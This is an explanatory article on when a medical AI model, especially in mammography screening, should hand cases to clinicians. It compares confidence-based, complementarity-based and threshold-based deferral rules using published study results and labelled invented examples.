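# Deferring to clinicians only where they add accuracy, when a medical model outperforms them

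## What is decided when a model hands a case to a clinician?

In medical artificial intelligence, deferral means that a computer model hands a case to a clinician, whose decision replaces the model's. A deferral rule determines which cases the model hands over. Much of the research on these rules concerns mammograms, the breast X-rays that screening programmes take of women without symptoms. When models were plainly worse than radiologists, there was little reason to let them decide any case alone. Choosing a rule has become harder as models have improved, because once a model makes fewer errors on average than a radiologist, it is unclear which cases the radiologist should still decide.

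A 58-year-old woman attends routine screening in southern Denmark, where the regional programme invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. Either a model or a radiologist has to decide whether her mammogram is normal. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial model on 249,402 screenings from this programme. The model first scores each image from 0 to 100, and the woman's highest image score becomes the score for her examination.

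To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to fix an operating point, the threshold above which the model calls a case positive. The Danish researchers tried two, 79.75 and 80.99. If our woman's mammogram scores 80.5, the model calls it abnormal at the lower threshold and normal at the higher one. After an abnormal result, the clinic recalls her for further tests, such as ultrasound or additional X-ray views. About 2.7% of the Danish screenings led to recall, and only 0.8% of all screenings involved a cancer, so most recalled women did not have cancer.

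Researchers later judge whether the decision was right by comparing it with a reference standard, the evidence they accept as the truth about a case. Kühl and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if the national registries recorded a diagnosis after a recall, or before her next screening within 24 months. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, after a screen judged normal, are called interval cancers, and they made up 558 of the 2,033 cancers in the data. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a clinician or model calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases called negative. In Denmark, the first radiologist to read each screen had a sensitivity of 63.5% and a specificity of 97.7%.

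An accuracy figure for a clinician or a model means little without the reference standard behind it and, for a model, the threshold and equipment used. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, report a sensitivity of 88.5% for radiologists' joint decisions in a Swiss programme, compared with 74.0% in Denmark. Swiss radiologists may be better, but the Swiss study also followed women for interval cancers for only one year, and a shorter follow-up finds fewer missed cancers. The model's threshold matters as much. The model in the Swiss study flagged 18.6% of examinations with one threshold for all mammography machines and 12.7% with a separate threshold for each make, while its sensitivity rose slightly, from 83.8% to 85.4%.

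The "clinician" to whom a model defers may be one person or a whole procedure. In the United States, mammograms usually get a single reading, in which one radiologist decides. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two readers judge each mammogram and a third reader or a conference settles disagreements. In Denmark, the third reader, or arbitrator, is usually among the most experienced radiologists and sees both earlier verdicts. In Germany, one suspicious reading is enough to convene a conference of both readers and a head radiologist, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

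### Deferral and assistance

Under deferral, if the model hands our woman's mammogram to a radiologist, the radiologist's reading is final and the model's is not used. Otherwise, the model's reading is final and no radiologist needs to look at the mammogram.

When a model assists, the radiologist still decides, with the model's score or its marks on the image in view. The best-known trial of AI in breast screening, the Swedish MASAI trial, mostly tested this kind of assistance. The software sent lower-risk examinations to one reader and high-risk examinations to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, and gave those readers decision support. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the final results for 105,934 randomized women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8%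 under ordinary double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is strong evidence for this arrangement, but not direct evidence for letting a model decide alone, because at least one radiologist was due to read every examination.

Some designs fall between the two. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the model acted as an independent third reader. The radiologists did not see its results while reading, but an examination with a high enough score from the model went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it, and people still made the final decision.

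The distinction matters in practice because advice can change a clinician's decision. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes a mammography experiment in which trainees were right about 80% of the time when the model's suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Psychologists call this tendency to follow the model automation bias. Clinicians also ignore good advice, and *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, treats both misuse and disuse as common failures of systems that offer a second opinion. A radiologist who decides a deferred case without seeing the model's output can't be swayed by that output, but nobody checks the cases the model keeps. For that reason, Blum and colleagues, who simulated a model that recalled women by itself, add that letting a model do this in practice would be neither ethically nor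 legally permissible.

### Better than which clinician?

Claims that a model outperforms clinicians are fairly recent. *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* cites an earlier *British Medical Journal* review of 36 AI systems, which found 94% of them less accurate than a single radiologist. More recently, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* that Google's model had a sensitivity of 54.1% on British mammograms, against 43.7% for the first reader. Its specificity was within the margin they had set in advance, and it also compared well with the consensus decision.

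The model does not always do better in that last comparison, and three other sets of data show how much the result depends on what it is compared with. The British figures in the table come from *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), the preprint that introduced the deferral system CoDoC.

| Data | Model alone | First reader | Double reading with arbitration or consensus |
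|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark (Kühl and colleagues) | 63.6 / 97.5 | 63.5 / 97.7 | 74.0 / 97.8 |
| United Kingdom (Dvijotham and colleagues) | 64.9 / 93.9 | 62.7 / 92.8 | 67.6 / 96.1 |
| Switzerland (Blum and colleagues) | 85.4 / 87.7 | not given | 88.5 / 97.4 |

*Sensitivity / specificity, in per cent. The rows use different reference standards, so only figures within a row are comparable.*

In the British data, the model has higher sensitivity and specificity than the first reader but lower than double reading, so whether it outperforms clinicians depends on the comparison. In Denmark, the model matches the first reader, but its sensitivity is about ten percentage points lower than that of double reading. The Swiss model does worst against double reading, even though the researchers chose its thresholds on the same mammograms they used to evaluate it, which should have made its results look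 better. They also gave sensitivity and specificity equal weight when choosing the thresholds. A stricter threshold would have recalled fewer healthy women but missed more cancers.

Comparing a model with the average reader can hide the readers it does not outperform. *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that one system did better than 61% of 101 radiologists, which means it did not beat the other 39%.

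Readers can vary widely in specificity. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the first readers averaged 84.5%, compared with 71.5% for the model, and the most specific first reader reached 96.8%. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* cautions that evidence of AI matching a single radiologist comes mainly from test sets with extra cancers added and from retrospective comparisons with single readers.

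A model and a reader can also perform equally well on average but make different errors. At the lower Danish threshold, the model found 1,292 cancers and the first reader found 1,291, yet they disagreed on 23% of all cancers. The model caught 126 of the interval cancers, against 39 for the first reader, but missed more of the cancers that screening had found. Because of this complementarity, a combination could outperform both, provided there is some way to tell which cases each is likely to get wrong.

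### Three policies for handing over a case

The oldest policy lets a model abstain when it is unsure. Chow's rule (1970) sets a fixed penalty *c* for abstaining and a penalty of 1 for an error. Let *p* be the probability that our woman has cancer, given her mammogram. Calling her healthy is wrong with probability *p*, and calling cancer is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. The model should therefore answer only if the call less likely to be wrong has an error probability below *c*. It calls cancer if *p* is above 1 − *c*, calls healthy if *p* is below *c*, and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where any probability above 0.8 leads to a positive call, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

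Chow's rule does not account for the clinician's accuracy. As *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) points out, the penalty for deferring is constant, so it is the same for an easy image as for a hard one. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) notes that the problem with two deciders reduces to Chow's rule if the second decider is always right. The penalty *c* then represents only the burden of consulting the clinician. But radiologists make mistakes, and they make more of them on some mammograms than on others.

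In uncertainty-based deferral, the model decides the cases it is confident about, as in Chow's rule, but refers the rest to a radiologist instead of abstaining. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed this approach for mammography, calling it decision referral. It is easy to explain and gives radiologists the cases that look difficult, but a case that is difficult for the model may be just as difficult for them.

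*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) used Norwegian data to examine a system that labels some examinations negative and some positive, and leaves the others to radiologists. In one configuration it labelled 70% negative and 3% positive. The negative group contained 107 cancers that screening had found, and for 12 of them both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion. The model was confidently wrong about these 12, so a rule based only on its confidence would not have sent them to a clinician. The unclassified group contained 999 cancers that screening had found and 843 interval cancers that it had not. Some of the 843 may have left no visible trace on the mammogram, but there is still little reason to expect a better result from handing those examinations to the same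 radiologists.

Complementarity-based deferral compares the model and the clinician on the case at hand. In this invented example, a missed cancer and a false alarm count the same. Suppose the model puts the chance of cancer at 30% and calls the mammogram normal, so it has a 30% chance of being wrong. Under Chow's rule with *c* = 0.2, it hands the case over. But if radiologists get 40% of such mammograms wrong, the model should keep it. On another mammogram, the model puts the chance of cancer at 5%, while radiologists err on only 2% of similar images. That case should go to the radiologist even though the model is confident. Screening programmes usually treat a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm, so they would weight the errors differently but still compare the model with the radiologist.

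Nobody knows these error rates for an individual woman, so they have to be estimated from past cases. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns from such cases whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right at a given score. The estimates also depend on who receives the case. The British first reader was weaker than the model on both measures, so a rule for deferring to that reader has to pick out the exceptions where the reader does better. Double reading was stronger than the same model on both measures, so more cases may be worth handing over, although each requires at least two readings.

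## If the model is better on average, which cases should still go to a clinician?

Radiologists' time is limited, so a deferral rule has to weigh the accuracy a reading is likely to add against the time it takes. Let *m* be the probability that the model is right about a case, and *h* the probability that the clinician is right. Both are estimates made from what is known before the handover, such as the image, the model's score and the woman's age. Let *c* be the smallest gain in accuracy, *h* − *m*, that justifies a reading. A programme that sets *c* at 0.02 would accept up to 50 readings to prevent one error.

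If the model keeps the case, the expected loss is its chance of being wrong, 1 − *m*. If the clinician decides, the expected loss is 1 − *h*, plus *c* for the reading. Deferral therefore has the lower expected loss when

*h* − *m* > *c*

The total loss is the sum of the losses on individual cases, so choosing the decider with the smaller loss on each case minimizes the total. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* proves this for any two deciders and shows that a cap on the deferral rate leads to the same rule. If a department's radiologists had time for only 5% of examinations, the department would rank all examinations by *h* − *m* and give the radiologists the top 5%. When several clinicians are available, *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) assigns each case to whichever candidate, including the model, is most likely to be right.

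Choosing the wrong one to decide a case adds many expected errors only when the model and the clinician differ a lot in accuracy on it. If they are equally accurate, sending the case to the clinician just wastes a reading. If the model has a 90% chance of being right and the clinician 60%, it also adds 0.3 expected errors. This calculation treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, whereas CoDoC uses a version of the deferral rule that weighs sensitivity against specificity.

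The inequality doesn't include the model's average accuracy. If the model is better on average, then *h* − *m* is negative on average, but it can still be well above zero for some cases. When the model and the clinician are both right or both wrong, accuracy is the same whoever decides. Deferral corrects an error only when the clinician is right and the model is wrong, so it can't raise accuracy by more than the share of such cases.

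### A thousand cases

In this invented example, a model and a clinician have each judged the same 1,000 cases.

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 850 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 30 | 40 |

*Invented numbers of cases, out of 1,000.*

The model is right on 930 cases (93.0%) and the clinician on 880 (88.0%), but the clinician is right on 30 of the 70 cases the model gets wrong. Perfect deferral would send only those 30 cases to the clinician, a deferral rate of 3%, and raise accuracy to 96.0%. No deferral rule can correct the other 40 errors, because the clinician gets those cases wrong too.

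Perfect deferral is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the right answers in advance. Its accuracy is still worth calculating before anyone builds a deferral rule, and this takes only past cases with the model's decision, the clinician's decision and a reference standard. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* reports the necessary counts for 454 women who developed cancer in the other breast. Detection software and radiologists both found 205 of the cancers on mammograms. The software alone found 66, the radiologists alone found 38, and neither found 145. The software's sensitivity was 59.7% and the radiologists' was 53.5%, so perfect deferral could have raised sensitivity to about 68%. Because all 454 women had cancer, the counts can't show how many false alarms a real rule would have caused.

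Suppose the hospital in the invented example uses uncertainty-based deferral and sends a clinician the 100 cases on which the model is least certain. The model is right on 65 of these and the clinician on 55. Deferring all of them therefore lowers total accuracy from 93.0% to 92.0%, and the hospital also pays for 100 readings.

This happens even though the model's uncertainty predicts its errors well, with half of its 70 errors falling in that tenth of the cases. But the clinician also does much worse than usual on those cases. If the clinician had been right on 88 of the 100, in line with their overall average, deferring them would have raised accuracy to 95.3%. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* shows that, in general, the model's confidence is enough to choose which cases to defer if it ranks them in the same order as the model's advantage over the second decider. A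 second decider with the same error rate on every case meets that condition, even if the rate is high.

Suppose also that 30 of the 100 uncertain cases share some recognisable feature, such as scarring from earlier surgery, and that the clinician is right on 20 of these and the model on 12. Deferring only these 30 gives 938 correct decisions, or 93.8%. The hospital avoids eight errors with 30 readings, about 0.27 errors per reading, so deferring these cases is worthwhile if *c* is below that. On the other 70 uncertain cases, the model is right on 53 and the clinician on 35, so deferring them would add 18 errors.

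The selective rule hands over as many cases as perfect deferral would, but it makes only eight of the possible 30 corrections. The clinician is wrong on ten of those cases, and the model would have been right anyway on some of the others. A hospital would also need far more than 30 past cases to be confident that the difference between 20 and 12 was not due to chance.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found much the same pattern outside medicine. They gave GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, and more than 420 members of the public questions that ranged from scientific knowledge to spotting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the participants' majority vote was right on 49.9%. The participants were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so deferring to the participants on exactly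 those questions would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The best deferral rule based on confidence reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, while unaided participants were right 28.4% of the time. Taking the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 53.3%. The participants therefore knew some things the model did not, but its confidence was a poor guide to which questions they could help with. None of them were experts in the subjects of the questions, so radiologists reading mammograms could well add more than they did.

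### Why the same cases are hard for both

A model and a radiologist usually look at the same image, so a tumour that is faint or hidden by dense tissue is harder for both to detect. Models also learn from labels that people assigned, so a model may be unsure about an image because the doctors who labelled similar images disagreed. For some cases, the reference standard itself is unreliable. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* describes the extreme version, in which the recorded answer is effectively random. The model has low confidence in these cases, so a confidence-based rule defers them, but the second decider can do no better than chance either.

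The ceiling depends heavily on how much the model's and clinician's errors overlap. If the errors in the invented example were independent, the clinician would be right on 88% of the 70 cases the model gets wrong, or about 62 of them, and perfect deferral would reach 99.2% accuracy. In the table, the clinician is right on only 30 of the 70. With the same average accuracies, 93.0% for the model and 88.0% for the clinician, the ceiling could be as low as 93.0% if the clinician made all 70 of the model's errors and 50 others.

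The real counts from the study of breast cancer survivors show a similar overlap. The software missed 183 cancers, and the radiologists found 38 of them. They would have found about 98 if their misses had been independent of the software's. Multiplying two published error rates would therefore greatly overstate what deferral could achieve. A hospital needs to count the model's and the clinicians' errors on the same patients.

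Correlated errors cause more trouble when nobody is sure how good the model is, for example when a hospital starts using it on a new group of patients. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse a person who receives an AI's prediction without knowing how closely its predictions follow the truth. If the person knew this, they would benefit from any information in the prediction that they lacked. Without knowing it, they can still guarantee an improvement if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors do not tend to coincide with their own. The more the errors coincide, the better the AI or the worse the person must be for the guarantee to hold.

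Byun and Wilder found that people and language models made positively correlated errors on forecasting and social science questions. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Their theory concerns advice to a person who makes every decision, so it does not apply directly to deferral, but the practical difficulty is similar. Where the errors of clinicians and the model overlap, a hospital needs good evidence about both before it can expect the combination to beat the better of the two.

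### How similar do the two have to be?

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) shows how two things together determine whether adding a person's judgment to a model's improves accuracy: how correlated their errors are, and how much their accuracy differs. The researchers took 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as chairs, boats and bears, and distorted each at four strengths to make 4,800 images. 145 participants made 28,997 classifications and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same images, and the researchers varied how much extra training each network received on distorted pictures.

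They combined judgements in pairs: a person with a network, two people, or two networks. They counted a mixed pair as complementary only if it beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. This test is harder than beating one network, and it is useful in medicine because the alternative to asking a radiologist may be buying a second model.

In their statistical model, each decider receives a signal of strength *a* pointing towards the right label, mixed with noise of size σ. The correlation between the two deciders is ρ. For two equally good deciders, the strength of the combined signal is

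(*a*/σ) × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

If the correlation ρ between two deciders is 1, the second adds nothing. At a correlation of 0.7, the second decider strengthens the signal by about 8%, and at 0.4 by about 20%. Steyvers and colleagues found correlations of about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network. A person can therefore be a better partner for a network than a second network would be, even if the person is somewhat less accurate than that second network.

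Across 320 comparisons with different networks, amounts of training and levels of distortion, mixed pairs did best only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues drew their predicted zone with a correlation of 0.33 between person and network and 0.71 between networks. With those values, the formula for unequal partners implies that a person is a better partner than a second network only if the person's signal is at least about 72% as strong as the network's. Even if the person and the network were completely uncorrelated, too large a gap in accuracy would cancel the benefit.

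By these standards, the Danish model and first reader look like a promising pair, since they were about equally sensitive but often found different cancers. Radiologists would add less to a model far more accurate than they are, even if their errors were quite different from its own.

Steyvers and colleagues' experiment combined both judgements on every image, so a person had to look at all of them. A deferral rule, by contrast, has to choose cases before the clinician looks, without knowing what the clinician will decide or how confident they will be. Low correlation shows that gains are possible, but the rule still has to identify the cases where deferring would help. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) lists two conditions for a team to beat its members: their errors must differ, and higher confidence must go with higher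 accuracy.

### What can a clinician know that the model does not?

A clinician can add accuracy by using information that the model never receives. A radiologist may have a woman's earlier mammograms, or know that she has noticed a lump. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) models this by giving the human a separate set of inputs, which may include facts that neither the model nor the deferral rule can use. The rule then has to predict from the image alone when those facts will help. Past records help only partly with this, because they contain the radiologist's decision but often not the information behind it. Statistical tests can check whether clinicians' decisions contain useful information that is missing from the model's inputs.

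Extra information helps only when it turns a wrong decision into a right one. If a woman's lump is already obvious on the mammogram, being told about it adds little. The working paper *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* makes the same point about AI advice, whose value depends on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

Clinicians are also likely to add accuracy on rare findings. A model may have been trained on only a few examples of an unusual tumour, while a specialist may recognise it from a textbook description or from one memorable patient. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* treats this kind of specialist expertise as a typical reason that deferral rules based on confidence fail. A specialist may be excellent on one subgroup and worse than the model elsewhere, and the model's low confidence doesn't distinguish that subgroup from other cases.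 Rarity also makes a deferral rule hard to fit, because a tuning set will contain few of the cases where the specialist's advantage is greatest.

The errors of models and people can differ in specific ways. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which AI and human readers had disagreed. The cancers missed by the AI had a median size of 9.0 mm, compared with 21.0 mm for those missed by the human readers. Because the sample is small and was selected for disagreement, it suggests how the errors differ but can't show how often they do. The finding is also hard to turn into a deferral rule, because a model can't refer small cancers to a radiologist if it hasn't detected them.

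Clinicians may also do better on patients unlike those in the model's training data. A model trained on one population or make of machine can be wrong about another even when its confidence score is high, so the score can't be relied on to identify these cases. A complementarity-based rule may not solve this problem, because it was also fitted to past cases. If a hospital starts using a new make of machine, it may be safer to send all of that machine's examinations to radiologists until there are enough outcomes to compare their accuracy with the model's. Deferring a whole category of cases in this way doesn't depend on the model detecting its own errors.

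### Predicting the doctors' errors as well as the model's

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, tried to estimate both sides of the inequality for individual patients. They studied diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the retina's blood vessels and can cause blindness. Doctors grade photographs of the back of the eye from 1 to 5, and patients at grade 3 or above need to see a specialist. The researchers trained a neural network on doctors' grades and tested it on photographs that many doctors had graded separately. The reference standard was the grade a group of doctors agreed on after discussing the photograph.

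Because each photograph had many grades, the researchers could estimate how likely a doctor was to grade it wrongly. They compared this with an estimate of the model's chance of error. The model was better overall, but on 5% of the photographs the doctors were less likely to be wrong. In a second set, with a noisier reference standard, the figure was around 10%.

Raghu and colleagues trained two more networks to find such photographs in advance. One predicted whether the model would be wrong, and the other predicted whether doctors would disagree with each other, as a proxy for doctor error. Each photograph's score was its predicted doctor error minus its predicted model error. The photographs with the highest scores, where the model's expected advantage was greatest, went to the model, and the rest went to doctors.

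Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the model alone about 4%. The best division of photographs between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The results were much better still when the researchers ranked the photographs by the actual difference in error between the doctors and the model, which nobody would know in practice. Most of the possible improvement therefore depended on predicting errors more accurately.

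Part of the improvement came from having more doctors look at each difficult photograph. Raghu and colleagues kept the total number of doctors' grades fixed, so each photograph graded by the model freed a doctor's grade for another. If the model graded half the photographs, each remaining one could get twice as many opinions, which the researchers combined by majority vote. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority verdict will be right about 90% of the time. The 3.5% error rate therefore shouldn't be expected when only one doctor reads each deferred photograph. The doctors also spent as much time in total as before, so accuracy improved but no labour was saved.

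Uncertainty-based deferral may also have worked better here than in the invented example because uncertain photographs went to several doctors, which is likely to work better than sending them to one. Raghu and colleagues tried a simpler score based only on how close the model's probability was to 50%. It too beat both the doctors and the standalone model, although by less than the score that also predicted the doctors' errors.

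The predictions also identified photographs that needed no doctor. The 35% of photographs with the lowest model uncertainty contained no model errors. Ranking with the two error predictors raised this share to 44%. Even a hospital that considers a model's errors much worse than a doctor's could let the model decide these cases. But the set of photographs was limited, so the model could still make errors on others ranked as safe. In the second set of photographs, two badly ranked cases in one of three training runs cut the error-free share from 24% to 10%.

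Using disagreement as a proxy for error also has a weakness. If every doctor makes the same mistake about a photograph, the network sees agreement and learns to treat the photograph as one that doctors handle well. The model may then hand over cases that doctors reliably get wrong. Fitting the predictor to a reference standard would avoid this, but it requires a trustworthy answer for every training case, which is much more expensive to collect than a second opinion.

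Mozannar and colleagues object that this approach trains the model before considering the doctors, so the model can't adapt to their strengths. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* gives an abstract example with two groups of cases, where the expert is already accurate on the larger group. A simple model trained for average accuracy will mostly fit that group too. It would be more useful if it fit the smaller group and the expert handled the larger one, even though the model's own average accuracy would be lower. Training the model together with the rule for handing over cases can therefore raise the best accuracy that the model and expert can reach together. A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it, so it can only improve the choice of which cases to hand over.

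## What did the mammography decision-referral studies find?

A hospital that can't retrain its model can still choose which of the model's scores to trust. Some early studies tested trusting only the low scores, so that the model cleared those examinations as normal before any radiologist saw them. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* (2019) tested this on 2,652 examinations, 653 of them with cancer, which a model scored from 1 to 10. If radiologists read only the examinations that scored above 5, their workload would fall by 47%, but 7% of the examinations with cancer would go unread. Clearing only scores of 1 and 2 would leave 1% of the examinations with cancer unread and reduce the workload by 17%.

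In normal triage, the model labels some examinations normal and radiologists read the rest. If they read those as they did before, normal triage can't raise sensitivity, because the model removes some cancers from their reading and never flags one they missed. Leibig and colleagues therefore added a second threshold near the top of the model's scale. Above it, the model labels an examination suspicious even if the radiologist would have called it normal. They called this the safety net, and together with normal triage it makes up decision referral.

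### How the two thresholds work

The German model gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9. The model classifies an examination as normal if it scores 0.04 and as suspicious if it scores 0.95. If it scores 0.5, a radiologist decides without seeing the score.

Leibig and colleagues simulated this rule on 1,193,197 examinations of 453,104 women, carried out between 2007 and 2020 at eight sites in the German screening programme. They used examinations from six sites to train the model, choose the thresholds and run a first test, keeping each woman's examinations in only one of these sets. The other two sites supplied an external test set of 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. Cancers were far more common in the test sets than in ordinary screening, so the researchers weighted the results to match the programme's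 usual mix. Vara, the Berlin company behind the software, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

The human comparator was one radiologist's decision, recorded before the consensus conference. The data contained no interval cancers, so sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected cancers that one radiologist flagged, and double reading has a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The German radiologists' sensitivity, about 87%, looks so much higher than the 63.5% of first readers in Denmark because the Danish figure also includes interval cancers.

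Compared with a radiologist who reads everything, decision referral changes the outcome only where the model is confident and the radiologist disagrees with it:

- Sensitivity rises with each cancer above the upper threshold that the radiologist missed, and falls with each cancer below the lower threshold that the radiologist flagged.
- Specificity rises with each healthy woman below the lower threshold whom the radiologist flagged, and falls with each healthy woman above the upper threshold whom the radiologist cleared.

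Normal triage prevents false alarms but misses some cancers, while the safety net finds cancers but adds false alarms. Together they can improve both cancer detection and the false-alarm rate only if the safety net finds more cancers than normal triage misses and adds fewer false alarms than normal triage prevents.

Leibig and colleagues chose the thresholds on a tuning set. They labelled each pair with two percentages. At 97/98, the model scored 97% of the cancers in that set above the lower threshold and 98% of the healthy examinations below the upper one. For each pair, they calculated the sensitivity and specificity of the model and radiologists combined, using the model's calls for scores outside the thresholds and the radiologists' recorded decisions for scores between them. They looked for the pair that raised sensitivity most without lowering specificity and chose 97/98, which raised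 sensitivity by 3.6 percentage points and specificity by 0.4 on the tuning set.

The researchers simulated a more automatic system than the product they had in mind. In that product, a radiologist would receive a prefilled normal report for each examination in the low group, and a warning from the safety net only after judging a high-scoring examination normal. To avoid guessing how radiologists would respond, the researchers assumed they would accept every prefilled report and warning. The results therefore describe deferral in the strict sense, in which the model decides the confident cases by itself.

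### A weaker model that raised accuracy

The table gives the results for the two external sites. Leibig and colleagues published 16 settings, and the four below show the range a programme could choose from.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly cleared by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2 | 93.4 | none |
| Model alone | 84.6 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Decision referral, 95/98 | 88.3 | 95.2 | 73.8 |
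| Decision referral, 97/98 (main setting) | 89.8 | 94.3 | 63.0 |
| Decision referral, 99/98 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 44.5 |
| Decision referral, 99/95 | 93.3 | 91.0 | 44.5 |

*All figures in per cent, from Leibig and colleagues' external test set.*

On both measures, the model by itself was significantly worse than the average radiologist, but decision referral in its main setting, which uses the same model, was significantly better. In a round of 10,000 women in which double reading would find 60 cancers, decision referral would flag one or two more of those cancers than a single radiologist would. It would also send nearly 100 fewer healthy women's examinations to the consensus conference. The model would clear about 6,300 examinations and leave roughly a third of the total for the radiologist.

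The last row of the table shows the radiologist's contribution. The 99/95 setting has almost the same specificity as the standalone model, but its sensitivity is 8.7 points higher. Nearly all of that difference comes from letting a radiologist decide the examinations with intermediate model scores.

Across the three settings with the same upper threshold, lowering the lower threshold means that the model clears fewer examinations and the radiologist reads more. The extra reading finds more cancers, raising sensitivity from 88.3% to 91.0%. But specificity falls from 95.2% to 93.3%, because the radiologist raises false alarms on some of the healthy women the model would have cleared.

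Referring more examinations to the radiologist brings quickly diminishing returns. In the imagined round of 10,000 women, moving from 95/98 to 97/98 gives the radiologist about 1,080 more examinations and finds about 0.9 more cancers, or one for every 1,200 readings. Moving from 98/98 to 99/98 adds another 860 readings but finds only about 0.2 more cancers, so each one takes several thousand readings, though this estimate is very uncertain because the counts are small. A programme can use such figures to decide how many extra readings it will accept to find one more cancer.

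Leibig and colleagues also measured how well the model's scores separated cancers from normal examinations. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen normal examination. The AUC was 0.951 for all external examinations and 0.982 for those on which the model was confident. Part of that rise is automatic, because removing the middle scores leaves cancers and normal examinations mostly at opposite ends of the scale. The comparison with radiologists on the same confident examinations is better evidence, and the model outperformed them there, although it performed worse than they did across all examinations.

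With the thresholds fixed in advance, decision referral raised sensitivity by 4.0 percentage points in the first test and by 2.6 points at the two new sites. The standalone model's single threshold was set to match the radiologists' sensitivity on the tuning set, but at the new sites the model's sensitivity was 2.6 points below theirs. Decision referral did not significantly reduce sensitivity for any lesion type, breast density or make of machine examined.

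Sensitivity rose more for in-situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the duct or lobule where they began, than for invasive ones (4.9 versus 2.5 percentage points). Some in-situ cancers would never have harmed the woman, so the larger gain may overstate the benefit to patients.

Leibig and colleagues simulated the workload saving for only one reader in a programme that uses two. They point out that if both readers used the model this way, the total saving would exceed that from replacing one reader with the model, but they did not test this. Clearing 63% of examinations would also save less than 63% of the reading time. When German clinics later used the same approach, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 30 seconds on unclassified ones, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography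 screening*.

### Between uncertainty and complementarity

Like uncertainty-based deferral, decision referral gives the radiologist the examinations with middling scores. But its rule also depends on the radiologist's accuracy, because of how Leibig and colleagues chose the thresholds.

Raising the lower threshold from 0.08 to 0.10, for example, would move every examination scoring between those values from the radiologist to the model. If radiologists had found several cancers in that range and raised few false alarms, the combined result would get worse, so the researchers would keep the threshold at 0.08. If radiologists had mostly raised false alarms, the result would improve and the researchers would raise the threshold. The search will therefore tend to leave a wider middle band when radiologists are more accurate, whereas Chow's rule would set the same thresholds regardless of their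 accuracy.

The comparison is still coarse because it applies to whole bands of scores. The rule has to leave both ends of the scale to the model and refer everything in between to clinicians. In the invented hospital with 100 uncertain cases, it could not have referred only the 30 with scarring, on which the clinician did better. It also could not have caught the 12 Norwegian cancers that both radiologists found suspicious but the model scored as normal, unless it lowered the threshold for every other examination too. The developers of CoDoC later criticised this kind of threshold search.

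### When the model and the radiologists find the same examinations hard

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands gave their model a separate measure of uncertainty. When the model was certain, it recalled or cleared the woman by itself; otherwise, her examination went to ordinary double reading. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), an announcement from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the study. It used 41,469 examinations from one screening unit in Utrecht, including some followed by interval cancers. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half.

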